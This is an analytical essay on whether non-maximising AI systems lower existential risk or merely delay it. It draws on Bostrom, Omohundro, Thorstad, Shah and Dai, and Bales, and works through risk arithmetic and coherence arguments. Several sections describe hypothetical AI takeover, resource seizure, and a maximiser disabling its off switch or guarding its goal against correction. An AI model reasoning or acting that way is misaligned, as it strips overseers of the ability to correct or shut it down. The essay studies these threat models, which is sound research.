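# Whether AI systems that are not maximisers reduce existential risk or only postpone it

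## Maximisers and why they were thought dangerous

Since the 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or some other permanent loss on that scale. The classic version of their argument concerns maximisers, which are agents that have a goal and always take the action they expect to achieve it most fully. Later writers have disagreed about how much of the danger comes from maximising and how much would come from any equally capable AI, however it chose its actions.

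### Utility and expected utility

A utility function gives a number to each possible state of the world, with higher numbers for the states that an agent prefers. Agents seldom know for certain what an action will lead to, so they need probabilities as well. The expected utility of an action is then a weighted average, as Briggs (2014) explains in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*: take the utility of each possible outcome, multiply it by the probability that the action leads there, and add up the results. For an action a with possible outcomes o,

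EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

A maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility according to its own utility function over states of the world.

Suppose a machine's utility is the number of paperclips it produces, and it must choose between two production runs. Run A yields 50 clips for certain. Run B yields 100 clips with probability 0.6 and otherwise jams and yields none. The expected utility of A is 50 and that of B is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, so a maximiser picks B. Someone who needed 50 clips by Friday would sensibly pick A, but that person has a different utility function, perhaps one that assigns 1 to any outcome with at least 50 clips and 0 to any other. Under that function, the expected utility of A is 1 and that of B is 0.6, so a maximiser would pick A too. A maximiser can therefore be cautious and have a modest goal, because the term refers only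 to how an agent chooses, whatever its goal is.

None of this is specific to machines. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, describes that theory as the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends, though risk aversion and infinite value are among the standing challenges to it.

### The paperclip maker

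In his early essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. This definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which is limited to one field, and the scientific community, which is too loosely joined to count as an intellect.

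A machine whose utility is the number of paperclips that will ever exist has no upper limit on its utility. However many clips it has made, a plan that yields one more scores above a plan that stops, so its work is never finished while usable matter and energy remain. Making clips takes metal, power, factories and computation for planning, so a plan that begins by securing more of these will often produce more clips. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adds that an agent with mature technology would need far less effort to acquire resources. Once it can build a self-copying space probe, it needs only one successful launch, because the copies can spread to other star systems without further launches from home. Expansion could therefore be worthwhile even if each extra star system added little.

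The same calculation applies to shutdown. Suppose the machine will make a million clips if nobody interferes, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its operators switch it off before it starts. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to make 900,000 clips on average. If it disables the switch, using effort that could have made, say, a thousand clips, it makes 999,000. The maximiser therefore disables the switch. It need not value its own survival for its own sake; it makes fewer clips if it is off. It would also make hardly any paperclips if its goal were changed to making staples, so it has a reason to protect its utility function too. Bostrom considers this reason in a sense more basic than self-preservation for software, which can lose a particular body or copy and carry on in another.

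People matter to a maximiser only insofar as they affect the quantity it maximises. They might switch it off, and their bodies are made of matter it could use. Bostrom writes in a footnote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

Almost every step of the paperclip argument also applies to an AI whose goal is to compute digits of pi. The general claim, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, including resources, survival, better technology and the preservation of their goals. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, first stated the idea in full in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). He used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a conference talk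 on the paper, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. It will resist being unplugged, because it can't play chess when turned off, and it will also try to copy itself onto other machines. He thought that capable systems of every architecture would end up this way, partly because an agent that does not behave like a maximiser can be exploited. This is a coherence argument, and it is disputed.

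Bostrom's 2012 paper built on Omohundro's work, though he disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He remarked that filling in a tax return is a fairly convergent means to human ends, yet nobody has a drive to do it. He paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This counters the objection that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be too clever to care about paperclips. However, the thesis concerns which goals are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) then made the case at book length.

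Capping a maximiser's goal does not by itself cap the effort it puts into that goal, as an example from Bostrom shows. An agent is to make exactly 32 paperclips, with utility 1 for success and 0 for failure. When it has made them, it cannot be quite certain that it has. If it is 99 per cent sure that there are 32 good clips, its expected utility is 0.99, and a recount that brings its confidence to 99.9 per cent raises that to 0.999. So it recounts, then builds better instruments and recounts again. The gains keep shrinking, but a further check never has lower expected utility than stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the same result for ten clips as a case of what Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure, to people's detriment. Bostrom states that the conclusion holds only if the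 extra effort has no downside that matters to the agent and no other action has higher expected utility.

### How far the argument reaches

Bostrom also qualified his argument in other ways. An agent without the technology to expand efficiently may use up more in acquiring extra resources than it gains from them, and one that competes with others of similar power may find that they have already taken the resources. These limits don't apply in the paperclip story, which is about an agent far ahead of everybody else.

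The philosopher David Thorstad raises a deeper objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He points out that Bostrom moves from the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals to the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The case for catastrophe depends on the still stronger claim that these agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

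This seems right about agents in general. The paperclip maker, by design, has nothing to weigh against a takeover that yields more clips, because its utility function counts only clips. A maximiser whose utility function gave enough weight to people's lives and freedom would rate the same takeover as very bad. The classic argument therefore assumes both that the agent maximises and that its goal gives people too little weight or none. How likely such a goal is depends on how well anyone can choose an AI system's goals.

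### Alignment, and goals that are slightly wrong

Alignment is the task of making an AI system try to do what people want, or what is good. Thorstad collects several definitions, some of which locate misalignment in a system's goals and others in its behaviour. He notes that on a loose reading almost any system would be misaligned to some degree. A machine that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count. Such a machine would worry no one, so proponents of the classic argument have to explain how a small error in the goal leads to a large error in the outcome.

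Maximisers were thought dangerous because they would give up any amount of something their utility function omits for a little more of something it counts, whenever the two compete even slightly. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person, because mass trials are the fastest route to a cure. The goal was good and lacked only the restrictions that any doctor would have taken for granted.

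Small versions of this mistake have already occurred. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. The agent did no harm because it could do nothing of consequence, but the stakes rise with an agent's power. According to a summary of Bostrom's 2014 book at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he thinks even a minor error in specifying the goals of a superintelligence with a decisive advantage over all rivals could be disastrous. Nobody would be able to correct the error, and the machine would have a reason to prevent its correction.

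Thorstad doubts that errors of this size are likely. Russell's example fits a machine that receives its goal as a bare formula, whereas language models have absorbed much ordinary moral understanding from human writing. When Thorstad put the cancer case to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, it rejected the tumour plan and gave the obvious moral reasons. This is some evidence that a capable system need not misread its instructions. It is weaker evidence about what such a system would do with power, because a system can know what people meant without having that as its goal, and Thorstad grants that a system that aimed to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans.

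### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. The term goes back to Bostrom, who in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes extinction from three futures in which humanity survives: it never reaches technological maturity, it reaches maturity in a form that is dismally and irremediably flawed, or it reaches maturity in good condition but later ruins its prospects. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity must end at some point, if only with the heat death of the universe, so extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it comes too early.

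The paperclip maker kills everyone, but another powerful AI system might keep people alive and comfortable while fixing the course of the future so that they could never change it. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on contested views about what makes a future valuable. In both cases, the size of the possible loss depends on how long the future could be. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 lives of normal length are still to come, even without space settlement.

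### Fast and slow takeoff

The time people would have to notice and repair a bad goal depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In his early essay, Bostrom thought this might take days rather than years, in part because a superintelligence could improve its own source code. A takeoff that fast leaves no time for trial and error. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, and people widely use successive systems along the way.

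Definitions of a "slow" takeoff differ. Kokotajlo, in an article for the research group AI Impacts, reports that Bostrom's 2014 book reserves "slow" for decades or centuries and calls a takeoff of months or years "moderate". The same article quotes a definition from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano based on economic growth, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, doubling takes more than two decades. So a takeoff that Christiano counts as slow could still be the fastest economic change in history. It would also fit precedent. In estimates of past world output, Kokotajlo found only two apparent cases of a doubling without an earlier one that took four times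 as long, both before 3000 BC, where the records are thin.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the fast view, went through the proposal line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He expected economic growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until the world ended abruptly, with no boom beforehand. He thought regulation and habit could keep AI out of most of the economy until some system could get round them. Christiano's measure would correctly class that future as fast, but Yudkowsky's scenario also shows that output can grow steadily while AI becomes dangerous.

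The classic argument suggests two possible responses to the danger. The paperclip maker does its damage by always taking the option that yields the most paperclips, so people might build systems that choose in some other way. A bad goal is fatal only when nobody has time to correct it, so people might also develop AI more slowly. Each response might remove the danger or only postpone it.

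## The argument that non-maximisers only postpone the risk

A non-maximiser is any system that chooses differently from a maximiser. It may stop at a result that is good enough, work only on short tasks, follow rules, or have no stable goal. A system that isn't looking for the most of anything has less reason than the paperclip maker to disable its off switch. The postponement argument accepts this much. It runs as follows:

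1. Non-maximiser designs lower the chance that an AI system soon seizes control.
2. AI keeps improving all the same and takes over more and more decisions, until AI systems are in charge of the future.
3. What happens then depends on what those systems favour, and a system can favour bad things without being a maximiser.
4. Nothing in a non-maximiser design ensures that anyone has solved alignment by then.

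Therefore, non-maximiser designs avert an early catastrophe but leave the later risk as it was.

In premise 2, AI systems are in charge of the future when their choices determine what happens in the long run, people's choices no longer do, and people can no longer reverse this. This could happen without a coup if people hand over decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, and later discover that they can't take them back.

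Premise 1 is a concession that non-maximisers are not dangerous straight away. Someone who rejects it holds a more pessimistic view and is making a different argument. A parallel argument applies to slow takeoff, because the extra years don't by themselves ensure that anyone solves alignment.

Premise 2 does not specify which AI systems end up in charge. They might be more capable versions of the non-maximisers, or maximisers that somebody builds later because maximisers work better or because nobody can prevent it. If they are maximisers, the classic argument applies at a later date, and the good behaviour of the earlier systems matters only if it helps people to prepare. Premise 3 matters most if more capable versions of the non-maximisers end up in charge.

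### Endpoints and pathways

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make a blunt version of the argument on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an answer titled *What if AI is developed only slowly*, they discuss AI that develops gradually and integrates gradually with society. They think this would very likely be catastrophic, because their predictions are "about endpoints, not pathways".

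Proponents of this argument don't claim to know the pathway. AI could become dangerous within six months if fairly dumb systems that think for a very long time turn out to be decent at AI research. The field could also stall for six years until somebody has a critical insight, which takes another six years to mature. On either path, they argue, AI keeps improving, people cannot improve themselves indefinitely to keep up, and AIs gain more and more power. The point of no return comes once some collection of AIs could take the planet's resources for itself. After that, the future goes poorly unless some part of the collection deeply cares about happy, healthy, free people.

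This answer to the slow takeoff case also applies to non-maximisers, because it doesn't depend on how the AIs choose. But it needs another premise to get from AIs being able to take the planet's resources to a point of no return, since people who build non-maximisers hope for systems that could take those resources but don't. That premise might be that people could no longer correct or replace such systems, or that at least one of many such systems would eventually take the resources.

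*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Katja Grace and Nathan Young, 2024) includes an argument called "loss of control via inferiority", which involves neither a maximiser nor a seizure of power. In this argument, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so most decisions probably go to AI systems. People then lose control of the future, and a future outside their control will probably be bad for them.

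The same list, which Grace and Young wrote for AI Impacts, includes two objections. The first is that people already own software that is far better than they are at its task and makes many "decisions" while carrying out their will, yet it does not seem to disempower them. The second is that companies are more competent than any single person, yet people can keep track of which companies deserve trust and make them compete for customers, and might do the same with AI systems. People can still leave both arrangements, whereas premise 2 concerns the point at which they can't. But both examples do show that someone can give up many decisions and still keep control.

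Some supporters of premise 3 do not base their case on maximisers. The forum post *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* doubts that the AI systems that matter will be maximisers but still considers AI an existential threat.

The closest match to premise 4 is a dispute about the wider case for AI risk. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed holes in an argument that begins with the claim that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied that current alignment techniques are likely insufficient to prevent an existential catastrophe, but did not discuss when one might occur. This is another claim about an endpoint, and it supports postponement only if better techniques are not developed in the meantime.

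### Shah and Dai on AI without goals

In January 2019 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, discussed whether to look beyond goal-directed AI. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) recalled that he had first seen the problem as giving an AI the right utility function. The writers he had read assumed, often without saying so, that any superintelligent agent must maximise some utility function over the long-term future. He thought this was false. A programmer can write an algorithm that selects actions without searching through them and rating their consequences by a simple function, and he saw no reason an intelligent system could not work that way.

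Shah's term "goal-directed" is wider than "maximiser", since a service that pursues a goal for an hour and then stops can still be goal-directed. He expected superintelligent systems to be goal-directed by default, though not inevitably, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. He wanted people to look for designs in which safety comes from how the system reasons, so that it would make no sense to ask what happens if the utility function is slightly wrong. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* he claims only that nobody knows enough to rule such designs out, and he says he isn't claiming to know how to build them.

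Dai asked in a comment whether Shah was more hopeful about these alternatives than about goal-directed agents, or roughly as pessimistic about both. If Shah was as pessimistic about both, Dai thought he should say so, to avoid giving people false hope. Dai himself was roughly as pessimistic about both, because he thought goal-directed agents had three advantages that the alternatives might struggle to match.

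One was the theory that researchers at MIRI and elsewhere had developed about goal-directed agents, which might one day let them reason rigorously about whether a given agent is safe. Christiano and others were trying to invent, from scratch, a theory of corrigible AI systems, which let the people responsible for them correct, change or shut them down. Dai did not know whether there was any such theory to find. Shah would also have preferred a formal solution, but he didn't think there was time for one and expected an adequate informal one to be okay. Dai answered that theory helps informal thinking too, and that he found corrigible agents really confusing to think about. Shah strongly agreed and called this the biggest downside of building agents without goals.

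Dai next argued that goal-directed agents give economic efficiency "for free". Anyone who builds something else has to solve efficiency and safety together, and competitive pressure may push them back towards a goal-directed agent. Shah took this seriously, but replied that some chance of causing a catastrophe itself makes a system less efficient. Once the relevant people believe in the danger, the alternatives can therefore compete even if they are somewhat less efficient in other respects. He allowed that some people might build the dangerous system anyway, because they underestimate the risk or are in a race. A further difficulty is that a developer keeps much of the profit from a risky system, while nearly all of the loss in a catastrophe falls on other people.

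Dai's last reason was that the alternatives mostly keep a person in the loop, so they inherit human flaws. People's values drift, others manipulate or corrupt them, and they cooperate badly. Shah objected that an agent's goal also has to come from people, so it would inherit the same flaws. Dai thought it need not, because the goal could refer to idealised humans, roughly people as they would be without those flaws. Shah asked why real people couldn't simply defer to idealised ones. Dai answered that real people might already be corrupt by the time they could make that choice. Shah then agreed that a goal-directed AI whose goal referred to idealised humans could solve the problem, and that it was unclear whether an AI without goals could do anything similar.

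Neither of them made the postponement argument itself. Dai concluded that the two approaches were about equally unpromising overall, and he did not say when either would fail. But his point about efficiency supports the version of premise 2 in which goal-directed systems displace the rest. His point about human weakness supports premise 4, because even if an AI system defers to people perfectly, a century under its influence could change what they ask of it.

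### What "only postpone" means in numbers

Let a be the probability of an early existential catastrophe from AI, and let h be the probability of a later one, given that humanity survives the early period. Humanity has to get through both periods, so

total risk = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − h)

Suppose, for illustration, that maximisers would bring an early risk of 0.30 and a later risk of 0.40, and that non-maximisers would cut the early risk to 0.05.

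| Case | Early risk a | Later risk h | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximisers | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Non-maximisers, later risk unchanged | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Non-maximisers, later risk lower | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.145 |
| Non-maximisers, later risk higher | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Either design, later catastrophe certain | 0.30 or 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

In a hypothetical set of 100 futures with maximisers, 30 end in an early catastrophe and 28 of the other 70 end in a later one. With non-maximisers and an unchanged h, 5 end early and 38 of the other 95 end later. Non-maximisers therefore prevent the early catastrophe in 25 futures, of which 10 end in the later catastrophe and 15 avoid both. So h is the share of those 25 futures in which using non-maximisers only postpones the catastrophe.

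This shows a slip in the argument's conclusion. Leaving the later risk unchanged amounts to achieving nothing in the long run only if h is 1. If h is 0.40, a design that does nothing about the later risk still lowers the total risk by 15 percentage points.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI and economic growth, has a formula with the same structure. The formula combines the probabilities that an AI system which has taken over is not well aligned and that it is not corrigible, then multiplies the result by the probabilities that transformative AI arrives and that it takes over.

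Some published guesses also separate earlier from later risk. According to *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a forum post, Christiano puts the probability that humans build AI systems that take over at 15 per cent. He gives another 7 per cent to the possibility that those systems don't take over but build even smarter AI, and a takeover follows later. The 7 per cent is the probability of surviving the first danger but not the second, so h is 0.07 / 0.85, or about 0.08. If some design removed all of the 15 per cent and left h unchanged, the total would fall from 22 per cent to about 8. By these guesses, the design would prevent most of the early takeovers rather than postpone them. However, Christiano's 15 per cent includes everything up to the time when human mental work is basically obsolete, which is a lot of risk for one design to remove. He also gives a separate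 15 per cent probability that people irreversibly spoil the future without a takeover or extinction, for instance through a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

Rescued futures may be less safe later on than the futures that would have survived anyway, but the arithmetic so far treats them as equally safe. A world that escapes an early catastrophe only because its AI systems happened to be non-maximisers may have careless developers and weak governments, and if so, it will probably still have them later. If h is 0.40 for the 70 futures that would have survived anyway but 0.80 for the 25 rescued ones, the total falls only from 0.58 to 0.53.

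The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise the same issue about safety in general in *AI Survival Stories* (2026). They compare humanity's protections to slices of Swiss cheese, where a disaster has to pass through a hole in every slice. How much several slices protect us depends on whether their holes are independent of one another.

### Risk that comes back every year

A single number for the later risk doesn't show how that risk builds up over time. Suppose the risk is a constant 0.5 per cent a year. The chance of a catastrophe is then 39 per cent over 100 years and 99 per cent over 1,000 years. A design that prevents a catastrophe this decade therefore delays one by 200 years on average, and over a long enough future that delay is its only benefit.

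Now suppose that the risk is 5 per cent in the first decade and halves with each decade after that. The first decade is about as dangerous as a decade at 0.5 per cent a year, but the risks of 5, 2.5, 1.25 per cent and so on add up to 10, so the risk for all time is about 10 per cent. If the risk falls fast enough, humanity has a good chance of surviving indefinitely without ever reaching perfect safety.

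A falling risk isn't always enough to avoid eventual catastrophe. If the risk in each decade is 5 per cent divided by the number of the decade (5, 2.5, 1.67, 1.25 and so on), the sum grows without limit and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Yet after 10,000 years the cumulative risk is still only about 31 per cent, so a claim that catastrophe is inevitable is of little use without a time period. Cappelen and colleagues focus on a few thousand years. In *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on their paper, Svarc points out that their premises need time limits, as do the four premises here.

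Some dangers also don't add up year by year. If the later risk lies mainly in one event, such as the first time AI systems surpass people in everything that matters, humanity faces that risk once. Postponing the event by 50 years may lower or raise the risk, depending on what people do in those years, but it doesn't add a new risk for each year.

Pure postponement, in which a design delays catastrophe without improving humanity's long-run chances, therefore requires strong assumptions. The later risk could already be close to 1, as it is over a long future if the yearly risk never falls fast enough. Or the design could raise the later risk enough to cancel its early benefit, as happens in the table when h rises from 0.40 to 0.56. The second case is plausible because years of harmless AI systems might persuade people to stop working on alignment and to hand over more decisions to AI.

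### Three ways out

The later risk depends on premises 2, 3 and 4 together, and a rough formula shows how:

h = c × u × b

Here c is the chance that AI systems come to be in charge, u is the chance that alignment is still unsolved by then, and b is the chance of an existential catastrophe if both of these hold. The formula counts the future as safe whenever people stay in charge or solve alignment in time, which is generous. It is hard to get h close to 1. Someone who gives each of the three a probability of 0.9 must accept an h of only 0.73, so more than a quarter of the rescued futures avoid catastrophe permanently. The 0.40 in the table corresponds roughly to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7. If u then fell from 0.7 to 0.18, h would fall to 0.10. An opponent of the postponement argument can dispute any of the three factors.

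Denying premise 2 means holding that AI systems never come to be in charge. Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories", or ways humanity could survive, and three of them could keep people in control. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity might ban the research, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy them. All three have to last. Scientific barriers may hold for decades but not for millennia. A ban has to hold despite every country's interest in the benefits of advanced AI. Oversight has to become arbitrarily reliable as AI systems become arbitrarily powerful. Non-maximiser designs could help with oversight, since a system with less reason to resist correction is easier to disable, but they don't restrain someone who builds a different kind of system.

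Denying premise 3 means holding that the future could go well even if the AI systems in charge favour something other than what people want. Nation-states often have conflicting goals without destroying one another, and AI systems in charge might likewise leave people a good life. Cappelen and colleagues don't count it as a failure to survive if AI has political control over humanity but allows people a good deal of autonomy in their personal lives. But Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example of an existential catastrophe in which a misaligned superintelligence conserves *Homo sapiens*, as people have conserved giant pandas, while creating a future of near-zero value. Forethought also questions why anyone should care only about drastic losses, since smaller improvements to the long-term future might matter more. The formulas above count every future as either saved or lost,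 so they don't describe well a case where a non-maximiser leaves people half of what their future could have been worth.

Denying premise 4 means expecting alignment to be solved in time, perhaps because the design makes it easier. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the aim should be AI systems that follow instructions safely, and that this project tolerates much more error than one that relies on an AI's long-term goals being right. The most important requirement is that the system is motivated to reject rogue actions, whatever their long-term results. If this is correct, a non-maximiser design makes the problem easier and gives people more time to solve it. Dai's worry about what people will tell such systems to do remains. The extra time lowers u only if people spend it on alignment and if what they learn from weaker systems remains true of stronger ones.

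## Whether capable systems must be maximisers, and whether only maximisers are dangerous

If every sufficiently capable system has to be a maximiser, then non-maximisers are temporary, and the AI systems that end up in charge under premise 2 of the postponement argument will be maximisers. Premise 1 is that non-maximisers are less likely to seize control soon. This may be too generous to them, because an agent can fall well short of maximising and still have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

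### The coherence argument

Omohundro expected capable systems to behave like maximisers partly because others can exploit an agent that does not. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, turns this idea into an explicit argument and then rejects each of its premises. The argument starts from a piece of mathematics, a representation theorem, about an agent's preferences between options, where an option can be a gamble. The theorem has four axioms:

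- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
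- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B when the other 70 per cent is the same in both gambles, and likewise for any other probability between 0 and 1.

An agent that satisfies all four conditions behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function and always chose the option with the highest expected utility. It need not contain such a function or calculate expected utility, because the theorem concerns only its choices.

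Suppose an agent breaks transitivity by preferring bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots. It starts with an apple and pays a trader a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has an apple again but is three pence poorer, and the trader can repeat the swaps. A series of trades that leads an agent to a certain loss in this way is called a money pump.

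According to the coherence argument, an agent that breaks any of the axioms is open to a money pump. Developers and competition will remove such weaknesses from advanced AI, because a system that loses money this way is not very competent. Advanced AI will therefore satisfy the axioms and behave like a maximiser.

### Agents that cannot compare everything

The money pump for completeness is less convincing than the one with fruit. Suppose an agent prefers a painting in its frame (A) to the same painting without the frame (A-minus), but cannot compare either with a certain manuscript (B). This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between the manuscript and the unframed painting would prefer the framed painting to the manuscript. This agent has no preference between the manuscript and the painting, even when the painting is framed.

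The agent starts with A. A dealer offers B for it, and the agent may well accept, since it does not prefer A to B. The dealer then offers A-minus for B, and the agent may accept that too. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the painting without the frame, which is worse by its own standards than what it started with, and it gets nothing in return.

The agent can avoid this pump by following a rule of never taking an option that is worse than one it has already given up. After trading the framed painting for the manuscript, it refuses the bare painting and so ends with something it does not consider worse than what it had. Refusing is consistent with its preferences, since it never preferred the bare painting to the manuscript. The same rule would stop the fruit trader's losses after the first penny, but only by making that agent act against its preferences. Having given up an apple,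 which it prefers to a carrot, it would have to refuse a carrot that it wants more than the banana it holds.

The rule does not force the agent to rank the manuscript against the paintings. If the agent had started with the manuscript, it would never have given up the framed painting, so it could still swap the manuscript for the bare one. No utility function over the three objects allows both this swap and the trade of the framed painting for the manuscript. The swap requires the bare painting to be worth at least as much as the manuscript, and the trade requires the manuscript to be worth at least as much as the framed painting, yet the framed painting is worth more than the bare one. An agent can therefore avoid this sure loss without ranking everything on one scale, and some proposals for AI systems that accept shutdown depend on such gaps in an agent's preferences.

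Philosophers disagree about how strong this reply is. Bales reports that Elliott Thornley denies that any money pump argument for completeness works for advanced AI. Bales suspects that one does work for his own purpose, which is to predict a system's behaviour rather than to establish how it decides, but he leaves the question open. The rule also depends on memory, so an agent can be money-pumped again if it forgets what it has given up, or passes its possessions to a copy of itself without that record.

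### How much exploitation matters

According to Bales, nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity. The closest case involves an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but won't accept any risk of C to get A. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of C, and also a penny to avoid a 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent risk. That may be foolish, but it isn't a certain loss, because each penny removes some risk. Bales can imagine a capable system like this, for instance one designed to promote wellbeing that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A swindler who asked it for £100 and promised an infinite benefit would not necessarily succeed, because the system would consider whether the swindler was lying and what else it could do with the money.

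Even where money pumps exist, capable agents may not bother to avoid them. Many company boards decide by majority vote despite fierce competition. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has circular preferences like the fruit trader's, even though each member's preferences are consistent. Boards still vote, presumably because hardly anyone exploits their circular preferences or because voting has other advantages.

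To work a money pump, someone must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to offer. Most real-life exploitation relies instead on false information or ignorance, as when fraudsters deceive people or well-informed investors profit from what others don't know. Coherent preferences don't protect against either. Coherence also has drawbacks. Exact maximisation of expected utility is computationally intractable for an agent that distinguishes enough states of the world, so a real system has to approximate it or use a coarser picture of the world. Developers could also put the effort of removing inconsistencies into improving the system's financial judgement instead. A system with circular preferences might not prefer a consistent successor, because that successor would sometimes pay for swaps that are losses by the original system's preferences.

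Bales concludes only that the danger of exploitation pushes AI systems some way towards behaving like maximisers. The push is strongest in situations a system often meets and in those where others are likely to exploit it, which may include most of its dealings with people.

Grace doubts that a push towards coherence always leads to a sensible utility function. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges as sometimes better and sometimes worse than pears, so it decides to value the two equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that such failed repairs are less common than successful ones, though she doesn't know. She considers it an empirical question how quickly a given system would become more coherent, and how much goal-directedness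 it takes to cause a disaster.

### Every behaviour maximises something

If the coherence argument worked and every advanced AI system behaved as if it maximised expected utility, almost nothing would follow about what those systems would do. Even the fruit trader can be described as a maximiser if its utilities depend on the time. Suppose it prefers a banana to an apple at noon, a carrot to a banana at one o'clock, and an apple to a carrot at two o'clock. Its preferences are then no longer circular, and each trade gets it something it prefers at the time.

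Shah's example is a robot that does nothing but twitch. If we assign a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which the robot twitches at each moment, and 0 to every other history, the robot maximises expected utility. Bales does the same for any course of action by assigning positive utility to the actions the agent takes and zero to anything else. We therefore can't predict an agent's behaviour from the theorem alone. The paperclip maker is dangerous because its utility function ranks states of the world, rather than only its own movements as the robot's does.

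Defenders of the coherence argument can reply that they meant it conditionally. If a system steers the world towards certain outcomes, it will waste opportunities unless its choices satisfy the axioms. Long-term planning in the physical world looks like this kind of steering, and people want AI systems that can do it. This reading is reasonable, but the argument then depends mostly on the assumption that the system pursues outcomes in the world, because the theorem adds only that it will pursue them consistently.

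Bales similarly argues that the coherence argument is informative only if someone specifies which utility functions advanced AI is likely to have. He considers a function that gives one point for each game of chess won, with no limit on where, when or how many. A system with that function would have much the same reasons as the paperclip maker to acquire resources and stay switched on. Studies of current training methods, measurements of existing models' preferences, and arguments that successful agents tend to have simple goals might help people learn which functions are likely. But the coherence argument was originally attractive because it seemed to need no such knowledge.

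### Preferences over actions

A utility function can also rank an agent's actions, and some functions of this kind might be both useful and safe. Suppose one trading system's only goal is profit. A second system could assign a utility of 1 to whatever the first would do if that is legal, 1 to making no trade if it is not, and 0 to every other action. The second system would make the same legal trades as the first but would never make an illegal one, however large the profit. Its choices satisfy the axioms, so it doesn't have to drop the rule to be coherent.

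Chess programs are limited in a different way, because they choose only among legal moves. Real chess programs are far stronger than any human player, but they don't resist being unplugged, as Omohundro's chess-playing robot would. Breaking into the opponent's computer might win more games, but it is not among the options the program compares, so the program can play to win without pursuing anything outside the game.

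These systems may be harder to train than ones that pursue only results, because compliance with rules can take longer to judge. A trading firm can measure its profit every evening, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. One crude method is to train an unrestricted system first, then train another to imitate it except where it would break a rule. This roughly doubles the cost, which is a lot of money for a large model, but developers have their own reasons to pay it. A malfunctioning system with access to a company's accounts can do a lot of damage long before it is superintelligent. And a system that writes code about as well as a person probably loses little if its only goal is the quality of its code.

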